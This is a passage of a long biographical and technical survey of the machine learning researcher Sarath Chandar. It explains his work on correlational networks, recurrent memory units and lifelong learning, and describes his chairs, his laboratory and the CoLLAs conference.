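# Sarath Chandar: education, academic career and research

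## Education at IIT Madras and research on shared representations

Sarath Chandar is a machine learning researcher who has published on bilingual word representations, lifelong learning and explaining language models. Mila's profile page, *Sarath Chandar*, lists him as an associate professor at Polytechnique Montréal and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. It also lists his Canada CIFAR AI Chair and his Canada Research Chair in Lifelong Machine Learning. Polytechnique Montréal's *Directory of Experts* gives his name as Sarath Chandar Anbil Parthipan.

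Almost all of this work concerns neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after applying a fixed nonlinear function. Training starts with random weights, runs examples through the network and measures the error with a formula called the loss. It then computes the gradient, which describes how the error changes as each weight changes, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network does its task reasonably well. Its inner ("hidden") layers turn each input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation. In a good representation, similar things have similar lists, so the list for "January" is closer to the list for "March" than to the list for "petroleum".

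The name of Chandar's research chair refers to lifelong learning, also called continual learning, which means learning a series of tasks over time while keeping and reusing earlier skills. A cyclist who learns to drive, for example, effortlessly reuses their sense of traffic and can still ride a bicycle afterward. Neural networks are poor at keeping earlier skills. If a network learns one task and then trains only on another, the new gradients overwrite weights the old task depended on, and the earlier skill can vanish. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual way to avoid it is to train a separate model for each task. IVADO's *Lifelong Learning Systems* (a 2021 proposal to a Montréal research funder that names Chandar) points out that this means learning every task from scratch with a large number of examples.

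Chandar's first research was on making a skill learned on one description of the data work on another. He took a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering at Anna University in Chennai, and then a master's by research at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras) under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer science professor who works on machine learning and reinforcement learning. His thesis, *Correlational Neural Networks for Common Representation Learning* (2015), won the Biswajit Sain prize, which the department gives each year for its best M.S. thesis (IIT Madras, *Best Thesis Awards 2016*, 2016).

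### The correlational neural network

*Correlational Neural Networks* (Chandar, Khapra and colleagues, 2015) presents the model named in the thesis title. According to a footnote, Chandar did the work at IIT Madras and IBM Research India, though he had moved to Université de Montréal by the time it was published. The paper deals with data that come in two "views", such as the pictures and subtitles of a film clip, or the English and German versions of a sentence. If the pictures and subtitles of the same clip had nearly the same representation, a profanity detector trained on subtitles could also judge clips that have none, because it could use the representation regardless of which view it came from.

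Two older methods each solved part of the problem. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, finds weighted sums of the numbers in each view so that the sums from the two views rise and fall together as closely as possible. It aligns the views well but scales badly to large data sets, does not reconstruct one view from the other, and cannot learn from examples that have only one view. The second method was the multimodal autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input in a hidden layer and learns to reconstruct the input from that layer. A multimodal autoencoder learns to reconstruct both views from either one.

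In the lecture slides *Finding Structure in Data*, Ravindran stresses that a network able to do this is not guaranteed to have found a common representation. Some hidden units can respond only to the first view and others only to the second, with the output layer using whichever group is active. Reconstruction then works, but a classifier trained on the first group of units is useless when only the second group is active.

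The correlational neural network, or CorrNet, keeps the autoencoder and adds a direct reward for alignment. Write $x$ and $y$ for the two views of one item and $z = (x, y)$ for the pair. A single hidden layer serves both views:

$$h(z) = f(Wx + Vy + b)$$

Here $W$ and $V$ are tables of weights, $b$ is a list of constants and $f$ is the fixed curve. When only one view is available, zeros stand in for the other, so $h(x) = f(Wx + b)$ and $h(y) = f(Vy + b)$. An output layer $g$ then tries to rebuild the whole pair from the hidden numbers. Training minimises this loss over $N$ pairs:

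$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( L(z_i, g(h(z_i))) + L(z_i, g(h(x_i))) + L(z_i, g(h(y_i))) \Big) - \lambda \,\mathrm{corr}(h(X), h(Y))$$

$L$ measures the reconstruction error. The first term asks the network to rebuild both views from both, the second to rebuild both from $x$ alone, and the third to rebuild both from $y$ alone. The last term is the addition. Write $p_i$ for the amount by which $h(x_i)$ differs from its average over the data, and $q_i$ for the same difference in $h(y_i)$. The term is then the ordinary correlation coefficient:

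$$\mathrm{corr}(h(X), h(Y)) = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2 \, \sum_i q_i^2}}$$

The correlation is high when the hidden values computed from $x$ vary together with those computed from $y$. Because of the minus sign, higher correlation means lower loss. The factor $\lambda$ keeps the correlation term on the same scale as the reconstruction errors. Training uses gradients computed on small batches of data, which lets the method scale where CCA does not. However, each batch gives only an estimate of the correlation. Items with a single view can also be used in training, through a plain reconstruction term.

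To test the model, Chandar and colleagues cut images of handwritten digits down the middle and treated the left and right halves as the two views. Each half has 392 pixels, which the methods reduced to 50 numbers. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify digits from the representations of left halves alone and tested it on those of right halves, and vice versa.

| Method | Total correlation over 50 dimensions | Accuracy, left to right (%) | Accuracy, right to left (%) |
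|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 17.05 | 65.73 | 65.44 |
| Kernel CCA (allows curved relations) | 30.58 | 68.10 | 75.71 |
| Multimodal autoencoder | 24.40 | 64.14 | 68.88 |
| CorrNet | 45.47 | 77.05 | 78.81 |
| Same half for training and testing | – | 81.62 | 80.06 |

The correlation column makes CorrNet look somewhat better than it is. CCA requires its dimensions to be uncorrelated with one another, so it cannot count the same shared signal twice, but the CorrNet loss doesn't prevent several hidden units from carrying much the same information. The accuracies are better evidence, and on these CorrNet comes within five percentage points of a classifier trained and tested on the same half.

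The correlation term accounts for roughly nine of the thirteen points by which CorrNet beat the multimodal autoencoder in left-to-right accuracy. Without the term, CorrNet has the same objective as the older model but minimizes the three reconstruction errors together instead of in turn. That change alone raised accuracy from 64.14% to 67.82%, and restoring the correlation term raised it to 77.05%. In another trial, where each half had only to reproduce itself, transfer accuracy was 10.26%, about what guessing among ten digits would give. Adding the correlation term raised it to 73.03%. CorrNet's higher accuracy came with somewhat worse reproduction of the input. Its error in rebuilding a half from itself was 3.6, against 2.1 for the multimodal autoencoder, though the two were almost level (4.3 and 4.2) at rebuilding the missing half.

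### Two languages without a dictionary

The idea had begun with languages. Chandar's own list, *Publications*, includes a 2013 workshop paper called *Multilingual Deep Learning*, written with Ravindran and three researchers from IBM Research India: Mitesh Khapra, Vikas Raykar and Amrita Saha. A year later the same group worked with Stanislas Lauly and Hugo Larochelle of Université de Sherbrooke in Quebec on a paper that appeared at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) in Montréal in December 2014. Chandar and Lauly contributed equally to the paper, and Larochelle later co-supervised Chandar's doctorate.

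Earlier methods for giving words in two languages comparable representations mostly needed word alignments, which show which word in a sentence corresponds to which word in its translation. Chandar, Lauly and colleagues (2014), in *An Autoencoder Approach to Learning Bilingual Word Representations*, used only pairs of translated sentences. Their network takes "the dog barked" as an unordered bag of words, adds up the representations of those words, and learns to produce the bag of words for "le chien a jappé" from the sum. It also learns to do the reverse. Training on about two million English and German sentence pairs from the European Parliament gave similar representations to words that often appeared in each other's translations. The German word nearest to "oil" was "öl", and the nearest to "january" was "januar".

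In the test, a classifier trained on 1,000 English news stories labeled by topic had to sort German stories into the same four topics. It got 91.8% right, compared with 78.2% without the correlation term. The best earlier method, which did use word alignments, reached 77.6%, and machine-translating the German stories first gave 68.1%. When the classifier was trained on German and tested on English, the advantage over the earlier method shrank to 1.7 points, with 72.8% against 71.1%.

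The NeurIPS reviewers liked the simplicity of the approach but had doubts about the evidence. In the published reviews, one noted that Karl Moritz Hermann and Phil Blunsom had just proposed a similar method, also without word alignments, and asked whether the new one scored higher only because it had more data. Chandar and his co-authors responded with a new run on 500,000 sentence pairs, as many as Hermann and Blunsom had used. It scored 87.9% from English to German and 76.7% from German to English, compared with Hermann and Blunsom's 83.7% and 71.4%. But this run also used unlabelled news stories in each language. Without them, the scores fell to 86.1% and 68.8%, the second below Hermann and Blunsom's. Chandar and his co-authors argued, fairly, that being able to use such easily obtained data is itself a merit of the method. The reviewer still found the experimental setup too imprecise.

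Another reviewer's objection seems more serious. Sorting documents by topic already works reasonably well from bags of words, so success at it is weak evidence that word alignments are dispensable in general. The later CorrNet paper partly addressed this by testing other tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether a name in Hindi script and a name in Latin script were the same. It scored 81.56 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and false matches, against 72.75 for the multimodal autoencoder and 49.68 for CCA. On a second task, judging how similar two English phrases are, it averaged 46.8, slightly above the best earlier method's 46.2.

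The conference version of the 2014 paper had already reported topic classification results for English paired with German, French and Spanish, and the CorrNet paper covered the same three pairs. In that paper's comparison, CorrNet came first in four of the six directions. Machine translation did better from English to Spanish (52.0% to 49.0%), and a larger model by Hermann and Blunsom, which used extra French data, did better from German to English (79.1% to 74.2%). According to a footnote, Soyer, Stenetorp and Aizawa had since reached 92.7% from English to German and 82.4% from German to English, ahead of CorrNet in both.

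### A third view as a bridge

CorrNet needs paired examples of the two views it aligns, but for many pairs very few exist. Many photographs have English captions, for example, but few have Hindi ones. Janarthanan Rajendran, then at IIT Madras and later a member of Chandar's laboratory, led the work on this problem. *Bridge Correlational Neural Networks for Multilingual Multimodal Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Khapra and colleagues, 2015) uses one "pivot" view, usually English, and requires pairs only between the pivot and each of the other views. The loss is the same as CorrNet's, except that each batch of training data comes from a single pairing, such as English with French, and the four terms apply to that pairing. The model never trains on French paired with German, but it learns representations of both that are close to English and therefore close to each other. Twelve languages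 then require 11 paired collections, instead of the 66 needed to align every pair directly.

The team tried this on transcripts of TED talks in English and eleven other languages. They trained a topic classifier on one non-English language and tested it on another, in all 110 combinations, and did better than Hermann and Blunsom's model in 107 of them. Some of the individual scores are odd, though. A classifier trained on Turkish talks scored 0.950 on Arabic ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while one trained on Arabic itself scored only 0.266. It is hard to see how both figures could reflect the quality of the same Arabic representations, so the results are better evidence that the team's model improved on the earlier one than of how much it improved.

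Matching captions to pictures was harder. The model learned from photographs with English captions and from talks in English and French, using English as the pivot, and then had to find French captions for a photograph among 5,000 candidates. It scored 0.335 on a measure of how often the right captions appear in the first 50 results. Chaining two separate CorrNets, from image to English and from English to French, scored only 0.085, so learning all three views together clearly helped. The simpler method of translating the French captions into English by machine and using an ordinary English-and-image CorrNet scored higher still, at 0.414. Rajendran and colleagues accepted that this method was better for language pairs with good translation systems, but argued that their model would be most useful between kinds of data, such as audio and video, for which no translator exists.

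Chandar continued to publish with Indian collaborators after the master's degree. Chandar's publication list includes a 2016 paper with Saha, Khapra and Rajendran that applies the pivot idea to generating sequences, a 2018 paper with Saha and Khapra on answering chains of related questions, and a 2022 paper with Ravindran on lifelong learning. Chandar also lists an adjunct professorship in the computer science department at IIT Madras.

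## Doctorate in Montréal: memory in recurrent networks

Chandar did his doctorate at Université de Montréal under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural network research, and Hugo Larochelle, who had already worked with him on the bilingual autoencoder. According to Davidson's *Empowering machines with lifelong learning* (2020), he attended a summer school on machine learning in Montréal as a doctoral student. He received a doctoral fellowship from IBM in 2018, according to his profile at CIFAR, the Canadian research organization behind his AI chair. A 2019 paper lists his affiliations as Mila and Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups.

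The thesis is *On challenges in training recurrent neural networks* (Anbil Parthipan, 2019). Polytechnique Montréal's list of his publications, *Anbil Parthipan, Sarath Chandar*, and Chandar's own list also date it to 2019. One library catalogue that links to the same Université de Montréal record lists the date as 2020. Most likely Chandar finished the thesis in 2019 and the university put it online the year after, so 2019 is the better date.

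The abstract opens with the problem that occupied most of the doctorate, which is that a prediction can depend on something that appeared much earlier. In "the keys that my brother left on the table by the door were missing", the verb is "were" because of "keys", eleven words back. A network that reads the sentence word by word has to retain "keys" until it reaches the verb. It also has to learn from its errors that "keys" was worth retaining, which is harder.

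### The vanishing gradient

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next:

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the state left over from the previous step, $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights and $f$ is a fixed curve. The network uses the same weights at every step. Suppose it makes an error at the last step, $T$. To learn from this, training has to work out how the error $\mathcal{L}$ would have changed if the state at some early step $t$ had been slightly different. The answer is a product with one factor for every step in between:

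$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_t} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_T} \prod_{k=t}^{T-1} \mathrm{diag}[f'(z_{k+1})]\, W$$

where $z_{k+1}$ is the sum inside $f$ at step $k+1$ and $f'$ is the slope of the curve there.

If the state is a single number and each factor is 0.9, then after 100 steps the product is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. The early input has almost no effect on how the weights change, so the network doesn't learn to remember it. If each factor is 1.1, the product is about 13,800 and the weights jump wildly. To prevent these jumps, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013) proposed scaling the gradient down whenever it gets too large, in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*. Vanishing gradients are harder to fix, because scaling up the whole gradient leaves the early input's share of it just as small.

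The factors shrink partly because of $W$ and partly because of $f$. The usual curves, tanh and the sigmoid, flatten at both ends, which researchers call saturation. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but about 0.01 at 3. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so ten steps through it cut the gradient to a millionth or less unless large weights compensate.

The standard remedy was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It keeps a second list of numbers, the cell, and updates it mainly by addition. Gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 computed with a sigmoid, set how much of the cell to keep and how much new material to add to it. A gate that stays at 0.999 preserves about 90% of the cell over 100 steps. But the sigmoid's slope at 0.999 is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 at its midpoint, so the signal that would correct the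 gate is 250 times weaker, and the gate is slow to learn what to keep.

Chandar had earlier taken a different approach with Caglar Gulcehre and Bengio. In two papers from 2017 and 2018, they worked on networks that read from and write to a separate table of memory slots. The network can pick a single slot instead of blending all of them, which gives gradients a shorter path. However, this all-or-nothing choice has no gradient, so training has to approximate one, and methods that do this are hard to train or scale up.

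### The Non-saturating Recurrent Unit

Chandar, Sankar and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Non-saturating Recurrent Units for Modelling Long-term Dependencies*, went back to a memory inside the network and removed the saturating curves. Chinnadhurai Sankar was joint first author, and the others were Eugene Vorontsov, Samira Ebrahimi Kahou and Bengio. Their Non-saturating Recurrent Unit (NRU) has a hidden state $h_t$ and a memory vector $m_t$, which can be longer than the hidden state. The hidden state depends on the previous state, the current input and the memory:

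$$h_t = f(W_h h_{t-1} + W_i x_t + W_c m_{t-1})$$

This $f$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, however large. The memory then changes by addition and subtraction:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{k_1} \alpha_i v_i^w - \sum_{i=1}^{k_2} \beta_i v_i^e$$

The network writes an amount $\alpha_i$ along each direction $v_i^w$ and erases an amount $\beta_i$ along each direction $v_i^e$. It computes all four from $x_t$, $h_t$ and $m_{t-1}$ with linear functions, optionally followed by a ReLU, and rescales the directions to a standard length.

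Suppose a memory holds two numbers and starts at (0, 0). When the network reads "keys", it might write 2 in the direction (1, 0), which makes the memory (2, 0). It writes and erases nothing for the next ten words, so the memory stays at (2, 0). After producing "were", it erases 2 in the same direction, which returns the memory to (0, 0). Each step that leaves the memory unchanged multiplies the gradient along this path by exactly 1, without any gate having to be at the flat end of a sigmoid. Over 100 such steps, the factor would still be $1^{100} = 1$.

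Producing the writing directions could take many weights. With a memory of 256 numbers and four directions, the network would have to output 1,024 numbers at each step. Chandar and colleagues instead have it output two lists of 32 numbers and multiply every number in one by every number in the other, which gives 1,024 numbers from 64.

Without the optional ReLUs, an amount can be negative, so "writing" can remove content and "erasing" can add it. This version did better in every experiment except the one on language. Rescaling the directions can also shrink gradients when values are large, though the team found that this effect was smaller than with tanh or the sigmoid. The amounts and directions also depend on the old memory, so the gradient has other paths besides the one with factor 1. The team saw the gradient spike occasionally and capped its size during training.

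They compared the NRU with nine other recurrent networks on seven tasks. Four were versions of a copying test, in which the network receives ten symbols drawn from a set of eight, then a long run of blanks and a marker, and must then reproduce the symbols. With a fixed delay of about 100 or 200 steps, EURNN, a network whose recurrent weights never shrink or stretch the state, learned fastest. The NRU came second, and JANET, an LSTM cut down to its forget gate, needed two to three times as many updates as the NRU. When the delay varied from one example to the next, the NRU learned fastest, and EURNN did poorly because it had in effect learned to count a fixed number of steps.

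Results on the two tasks with real data were more mixed. In one, the network received the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time, in a fixed scrambled order, and then identified the digit. In the other, it read newspaper text and predicted each next character. This second task was scored in bits per character, which falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the actual next character, so lower is better.

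| Model | Digits: accuracy (%) | Text: bits per character | Text: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 89.86 | 1.48 | 67.98 |
| LSTM with gates preset for long memory | 88.43 | 1.51 | 67.41 |
| GRU (a simplified LSTM) | 92.39 | 1.45 | 69.07 |
| JANET | 91.94 | 1.48 | 68.50 |
| EURNN | 94.50 | 1.77 | 63.00 |
| NRU | 95.38 | 1.47 | 68.48 |

On the digits, the NRU beat the LSTM by five and a half points. EURNN came within one point of the NRU with about a tenth as many weights, although its hidden state had 1,024 numbers and was large enough to store every pixel. On text, the GRU did best, and the NRU came second in bits per character and a very close third in accuracy. Chandar and colleagues point out that predicting characters doesn't need very long memory. When they replaced the NRU's additive memory updates with multiplicative ones, its score on text improved.

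The paper's main result is that only the NRU placed in the top two on all seven tasks, while the next best models did so on three. Copying tasks make up much of that count, and on another task, picking symbols out of noise, every network except EURNN eventually succeeded. I'd give more weight to the fact that the NRU did well both at holding information for a fixed time and at text, whereas EURNN was excellent at the first and poor at the second, and the GRU was the reverse. The NRU's memory also had limits, as all the models showed some instability when trained on sequences of 2,000 steps.

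### Learning harder tasks without losing easier ones

Chandar also worked with Bengio and Shagun Sodhani, then also at Mila, on how a network can remember one skill while learning the next, which is a different problem from remembering a word for 100 steps. In *Towards Training Recurrent Neural Networks for Lifelong Learning*, Sodhani, Chandar and Bengio (2018) address catastrophic forgetting together with what they call capacity saturation. A network of fixed size eventually runs out of room for new skills, and this happens sooner if it protects the old ones better.

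Their benchmark has three families of tasks, each with 20 levels of difficulty. In the copy family, the network has to repeat a sequence of random vectors, with 5 vectors at the first level and 62 at the last. In associative recall, it receives a list of items, then one of those items again, and has to output the item that followed it in the list. In Sequential Stroke MNIST, it reads the pen movements of handwritten digits and has to identify the digits in order, with one digit at level 1 and 20 at level 20. That task came from Chandar's earlier memory work with Gulcehre and Bengio, and *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* later used a version of it.

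A network trains on 100,000 fresh examples per level. It passes a level if its recent accuracy reaches 80% for copying or 75% for the other two families, and after each level the researchers test it on all the others, earlier and later. Going from easy to hard settles the order of the levels, which matters because 20 levels can be arranged in more than two quintillion ways, and makes the number of levels passed a rough measure of capacity. Sodhani and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is simpler than real life, where nobody arranges tasks by difficulty or announces that a new one has begun.

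Against forgetting they used Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), a method that David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato published in 2017. GEM stores a few examples from each finished task, in this case ten. At every training step it computes the gradient $g$ for the new task and a gradient $g_k$ for each old task $k$ from the stored examples. If the dot product of $g$ and some $g_k$ is negative, a step that helps the new task would hurt the old one. GEM then replaces $g$ with the closest gradient that conflicts with none of them:

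$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g - \tilde g \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \tilde g, g_k \rangle \ge 0 \ \text{ for every old task } k$$

Take a network with two weights, a new gradient $g = (1, -1)$ and one old task with gradient $g_1 = (0, 1)$. Their dot product is $1 \times 0 + (-1) \times 1 = -1$, so they conflict. Removing the part of $g$ that points against $g_1$ gives

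$$\tilde g = g - \frac{\langle g, g_1\rangle}{\langle g_1, g_1\rangle}\, g_1 = (1,-1) + (0,1) = (1, 0)$$

The network now changes only its first weight, which the old task doesn't depend on. With a step size of 0.1, the original gradient would have lowered the new task's loss by about 0.2 and raised the old task's by about 0.1. The projected gradient lowers the new task's loss by about 0.1 and leaves the old task's roughly unchanged. In this example, protecting the old task halves the progress on the new one. The protection also depends on how well the ten stored examples represent the old task, and the network has to compute a gradient for every old task at every step.

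Sodhani and colleagues enlarged the network whenever it failed a level. They adapted Net2Net, a method by Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens for enlarging a trained network without changing what it computes. Suppose a hidden unit has the value 3 and an outgoing weight of 4, so it contributes 12. Net2Net duplicates the unit and gives each of the two units half the original outgoing weight, 2, so they contribute 6 + 6 = 12. The larger network initially performs exactly as well as the smaller one, but has extra units to learn with.

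In a recurrent network, exact copies gave the recurrent weight table identical rows. This made training progress very slowly, and the enlarged networks performed extremely badly. Adding random noise separates the copies but also changes the output, so the team used noise that sums to zero. In the example, the two outgoing weights might become 2.1 and 1.9, and the contribution would be 6.3 + 5.7, which is still 12.

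The combined model started as an LSTM with 128 hidden units and could expand once, to 256. Sodhani and colleagues compared it with two LSTMs that had 256 from the start, one with GEM and one without. The large LSTM without GEM was best at the level it was training on, but much worse at earlier levels. The large LSTM with GEM did better on earlier levels but passed fewer levels. The combined model did almost as well on earlier levels as the large GEM model and passed at least as many levels in all three families. In the main text, it is ahead in every family, but the caption to the results allows for ties. None of the models passed all 20 levels of any family.

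This is decent evidence that a network can start small and grow when needed, which is useful when nobody knows in advance how large it must be. The evidence that growing beats starting large is weaker, because some of the combined model's lead may come from extra training. After expanding, it got 20,000 more rounds of training on the level it had just failed, while the large models had to stop at their first failure.

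### What replaced recurrent networks

By the time these papers came out, language research was moving to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer compares each word directly with the words before it, so information from 100 words back doesn't have to survive 100 updates of a hidden state. It can also process all the words of a training text at once, while a recurrent network must process them in order. Large language models grew out of this design, and LSTMs and related networks, including the NRU, lost their central place in language research.

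State-space models still carry a running state from step to step, with an update simple enough to train in parallel. A recent abstract on Chandar's Mila profile page names them and transformers as the two dominant families of sequence models. Forgetting old tasks is a problem for transformers too, and it became the main subject of Chandar's work as a professor.

### Joint projects on dialogue, questions and games

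Chandar also joined several larger projects during these years. The earliest, from 2016, used recurrent networks to turn database facts into questions, and produced a corpus of 30 million question-answer pairs. Iulian Serban led the work, and Alberto García-Durán, Gulcehre, Sungjin Ahn, Aaron Courville and Bengio were also co-authors.

Courville and Larochelle also co-wrote *GuessWhat?!* (2017) with Harm de Vries, Florian Strub and Olivier Pietquin. The paper presents a game in which one player picks an object in a photograph and the other has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. The game tests whether a system can connect a conversation to an image.

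Serban, Sankar and 13 others worked with Chandar, Bengio and Joelle Pineau on Mila's chatbot, an entry in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. It generated candidate replies with many models and used reinforcement learning, a form of learning from rewards, to choose among them. The team won second prize for its demonstration at NeurIPS in 2017. Two years later, Sankar, Chandar, Bengio and two colleagues studied whether such systems effectively use what was said earlier in a conversation. According to Chandar's list, that work was nominated for best paper at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

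Chandar co-wrote "The Hanabi challenge", published in 2020, with 14 researchers, including Nolan Bard, Jakob Foerster, Marc Bellemare, Michael Bowling and Larochelle. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a limited number of hints. To play well, a program has to work out why a partner chose a particular hint. Chandar's laboratory later used the game to study how programs adapt to new partners.

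## Professorship, research chairs and a laboratory for lifelong learning

In 2019, the year he finished his doctorate, Chandar accepted his first faculty position, an assistant professorship in the computer and software engineering department at Polytechnique Montréal. He probably started around January 2020, when the first students joined his laboratory. That fall he taught a machine learning course, according to Polytechnique Montréal's *Sarath Chandar Anbil Parthipan*. By August 2020, when Davidson interviewed him, he was also a core academic member of Mila.

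CIFAR had named him a Canada CIFAR AI Chair on 9 December 2019, one of 34 that day, as Davidson (2019) reported in *Canada's top international AI talent grows to 80*. His first term began in 2020 and CIFAR renewed it in 2025, according to his CIFAR profile. The chair is a research grant that a professor holds alongside a university job. Canada's three national AI institutes nominate candidates, international reviewers assess them, and each chair comes with five years of funding for research and student training. By the end of 2019 the program had allocated $86.5 million and named 80 chairs, an average of about $1.1 million each. By May 2026 the program had grown to 143 chairs, according to CIFAR (2026).

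Chandar was still an assistant professor in November 2023, according to Polytechnique's summary of a radio interview, and has since been promoted to associate professor, the rank on his Mila profile. He is also an adjunct professor at IIT Madras and at Université de Montréal, where many of the laboratory's students are enrolled.

### The Canada Research Chair

The federal government made Chandar the Canada Research Chair in Lifelong Machine Learning on 29 August 2023. It is a Tier 2 chair, a five-year position for emerging researchers that can be renewed once.

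Polytechnique has published two figures for the annual value of Chandar's chair. The announcement, Polytechnique Montréal's *Canada Research Chairs awarded to professors Boulay, Karabulut Kurt and Anbil Parthipan* (2023), gives $100,000, while the chair's own page, Polytechnique Montréal's *Canada Research Chair Tier 2 in Lifelong Machine Learning*, gives $120,000. The difference is a research stipend. According to the Canada Research Chairs Program's *Nominate a Chair*, a university receives $100,000 a year for every Tier 2 chair, plus a $20,000 stipend in each year of a first term. The government added the stipend with money from its 2018 budget to help new chairholders set up their projects, according to the Canada Research Chairs Program (2018). Chandar's first term is therefore worth $600,000, and a second would be worth $500,000 under the same rules.

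Chandar's goals for the chair include designing networks with long-term memory and separate modules, so that a new skill can reuse some modules and leave others unchanged. He also plans to develop training algorithms specifically for lifelong learning. He wants systems to learn tasks from written instructions and to build on models already trained on large amounts of general data. These systems should retain old skills and improve them by learning new tasks, much as learning to drive can make someone a more careful cyclist. His group is applying the research to dialogue systems, drug discovery and medical AI.

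Mila's *Professor Sarath Chandar appointed Canada Research Chair* adds loss of plasticity, a problem his doctoral work had not focused on. A network that has trained for a long time can become worse at learning anything new. One cause occurs in rectified linear units. If training pushes a unit's weights until its input sum is negative for every example, its output and gradient are always zero. Its weights stop changing, and the network has one fewer unit to learn with. Fixing this can conflict with preventing forgetting, because resetting or disturbing weights to make them trainable again may erase what they had stored.

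Chandar has given two kinds of reasons for working on lifelong learning. In the 2020 interview he stressed that some deployed systems "become outdated quickly and have to be retrained every few weeks", which uses computing power, time and data. Davidson's article gives the examples of a self-driving car that encounters bad weather and a medical system that encounters an abnormality missing from its training data. In 2023 Chandar compared machines with people, who accumulate knowledge throughout their lives and reuse it, and said he hoped to make AI tools "more performant and trustworthy". The argument about retraining seems stronger, because researchers can test it by measuring whether an updated model matches a retrained one while using less computation.

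### The Chandar Research Lab

According to the Chandar Research Lab's *People* page, at least five people joined the laboratory in January 2020: the master's students Mohamed Abdelsalam, Akilesh Badrinaaraayanan and Mojtaba Faramarzi, and the interns Hadi Nekoei and Evan Racah. By late 2025 the lab's homepage showed 35 people, including Chandar. The group's stated mission is to develop interactive learning algorithms that keep learning from experience, and its main areas are deep learning, reinforcement learning, lifelong learning and language processing. World Wide's *Post-Doc*, an advertisement for four postdoctoral researchers in 2026, lists interpretability, safety and alignment, and continual pre-training among the topics for work on large language models.

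Janarthanan Rajendran, who had led the work on bridge networks at IIT Madras, was a postdoctoral researcher in the group from June 2021 to December 2023. Rajendran then became an assistant professor at Dalhousie University in Nova Scotia and has continued to publish with the laboratory. Andreas Madsen began a doctorate in the group in August 2020, finished it in November 2024 with a thesis on faithful explanations, and joined Guide Labs as a founding research scientist. Quentin Fournier joined as a postdoctoral researcher in January 2023 and became a research fellow at Mila a year later, while staying in the group.

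Many students have a second supervisor. Siva Reddy of McGill University co-supervised Madsen, and Chandar Research Lab's *Theses* also lists Irina Rish, Aaron Courville, Gilles Pesant, Amal Zouaq and Balaraman Ravindran as co-supervisors. Julien Cohen-Adad, who works on medical imaging, co-supervises Naga Karthik Enamundram. Enamundram was first author of a 2026 paper on how spinal cord measurements drift as researchers update the model that outlines the cord on scans. Researchers from IBM and Fujitsu have co-written papers with the group, and both companies have helped fund its work.

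Each fall the laboratory also helps students from groups underrepresented in AI apply to graduate school. Volunteers from the lab and its collaborators give them individual feedback on their CVs and application materials and help them prepare for interviews. Chandar Research Lab's *Grad App Help* describes the 2025 round as the third, with places offered on a first come, first served basis. The lab has also designed a five-week internship that teaches high school students Python programming and the basics of AI and includes a scholarship, according to its *High School Internship Program*.

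### The Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents

Chandar had organized a workshop on lifelong learning at ICML, a major machine learning conference, since 2016. The first Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents (CoLLAs) took place at McGill University on 22–24 August 2022. Chandar edited its proceedings with Doina Precup, a reinforcement learning researcher at McGill, and Razvan Pascanu, whose work on exploding gradients he had drawn on in his doctorate. The volume, PMLR's *Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents* (2022), contains more than 60 papers.

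Chandar writes on his homepage that he created the conference, whereas Mila wrote in its 2023 announcement that he co-created it. "Co-created" seems safer, since three people edited the first proceedings. He was a program chair in 2022 and 2023, and in August 2023 he announced that he would be a general chair in 2024.

In March 2026 Chandar (2026) posted the call for papers, *CoLLAs 2026 (the 5th Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents)*, on a public mailing list. Its program chairs, Martin Mundt and Eleni Triantafillou, invited work on any way of adapting a model, including a single round of extra training or merging two models. They also listed safety alignment, model editing (changing particular facts or behaviors in a trained model) and unlearning (removing the influence of particular data). Some of this breadth is old, as the 2022 proceedings already had a paper on unlearning. The bigger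 change is that adapting large language models now counts as a central part of the subject, even when a model learns only one new thing. The conference remains small, with 37 papers in ML Anthology's *CoLLAs 2025*.

### Updating a language model instead of retraining it

One of those 37 papers, *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), tests the cost argument on language models. Istabrak Abbes, a master's student in the laboratory, and Gopeshh Subbaraj led the work with Rish, Chandar, Matthew Riemer and colleagues at Fujitsu. They trained models of four sizes (99 million, 560 million, 1.1 billion and 5.7 billion weights) on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, then on the same amount of French, then German.

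Suppose a developer wants to train a model on five languages, adding them one at a time, with 100 billion tokens for each. If the developer retrains from scratch on all the data so far after each addition, the model processes 100 + 200 + 300 + 400 + 500 = 1,500 billion tokens. Training only on each new language takes 500 billion, but the model may get worse at the earlier ones.

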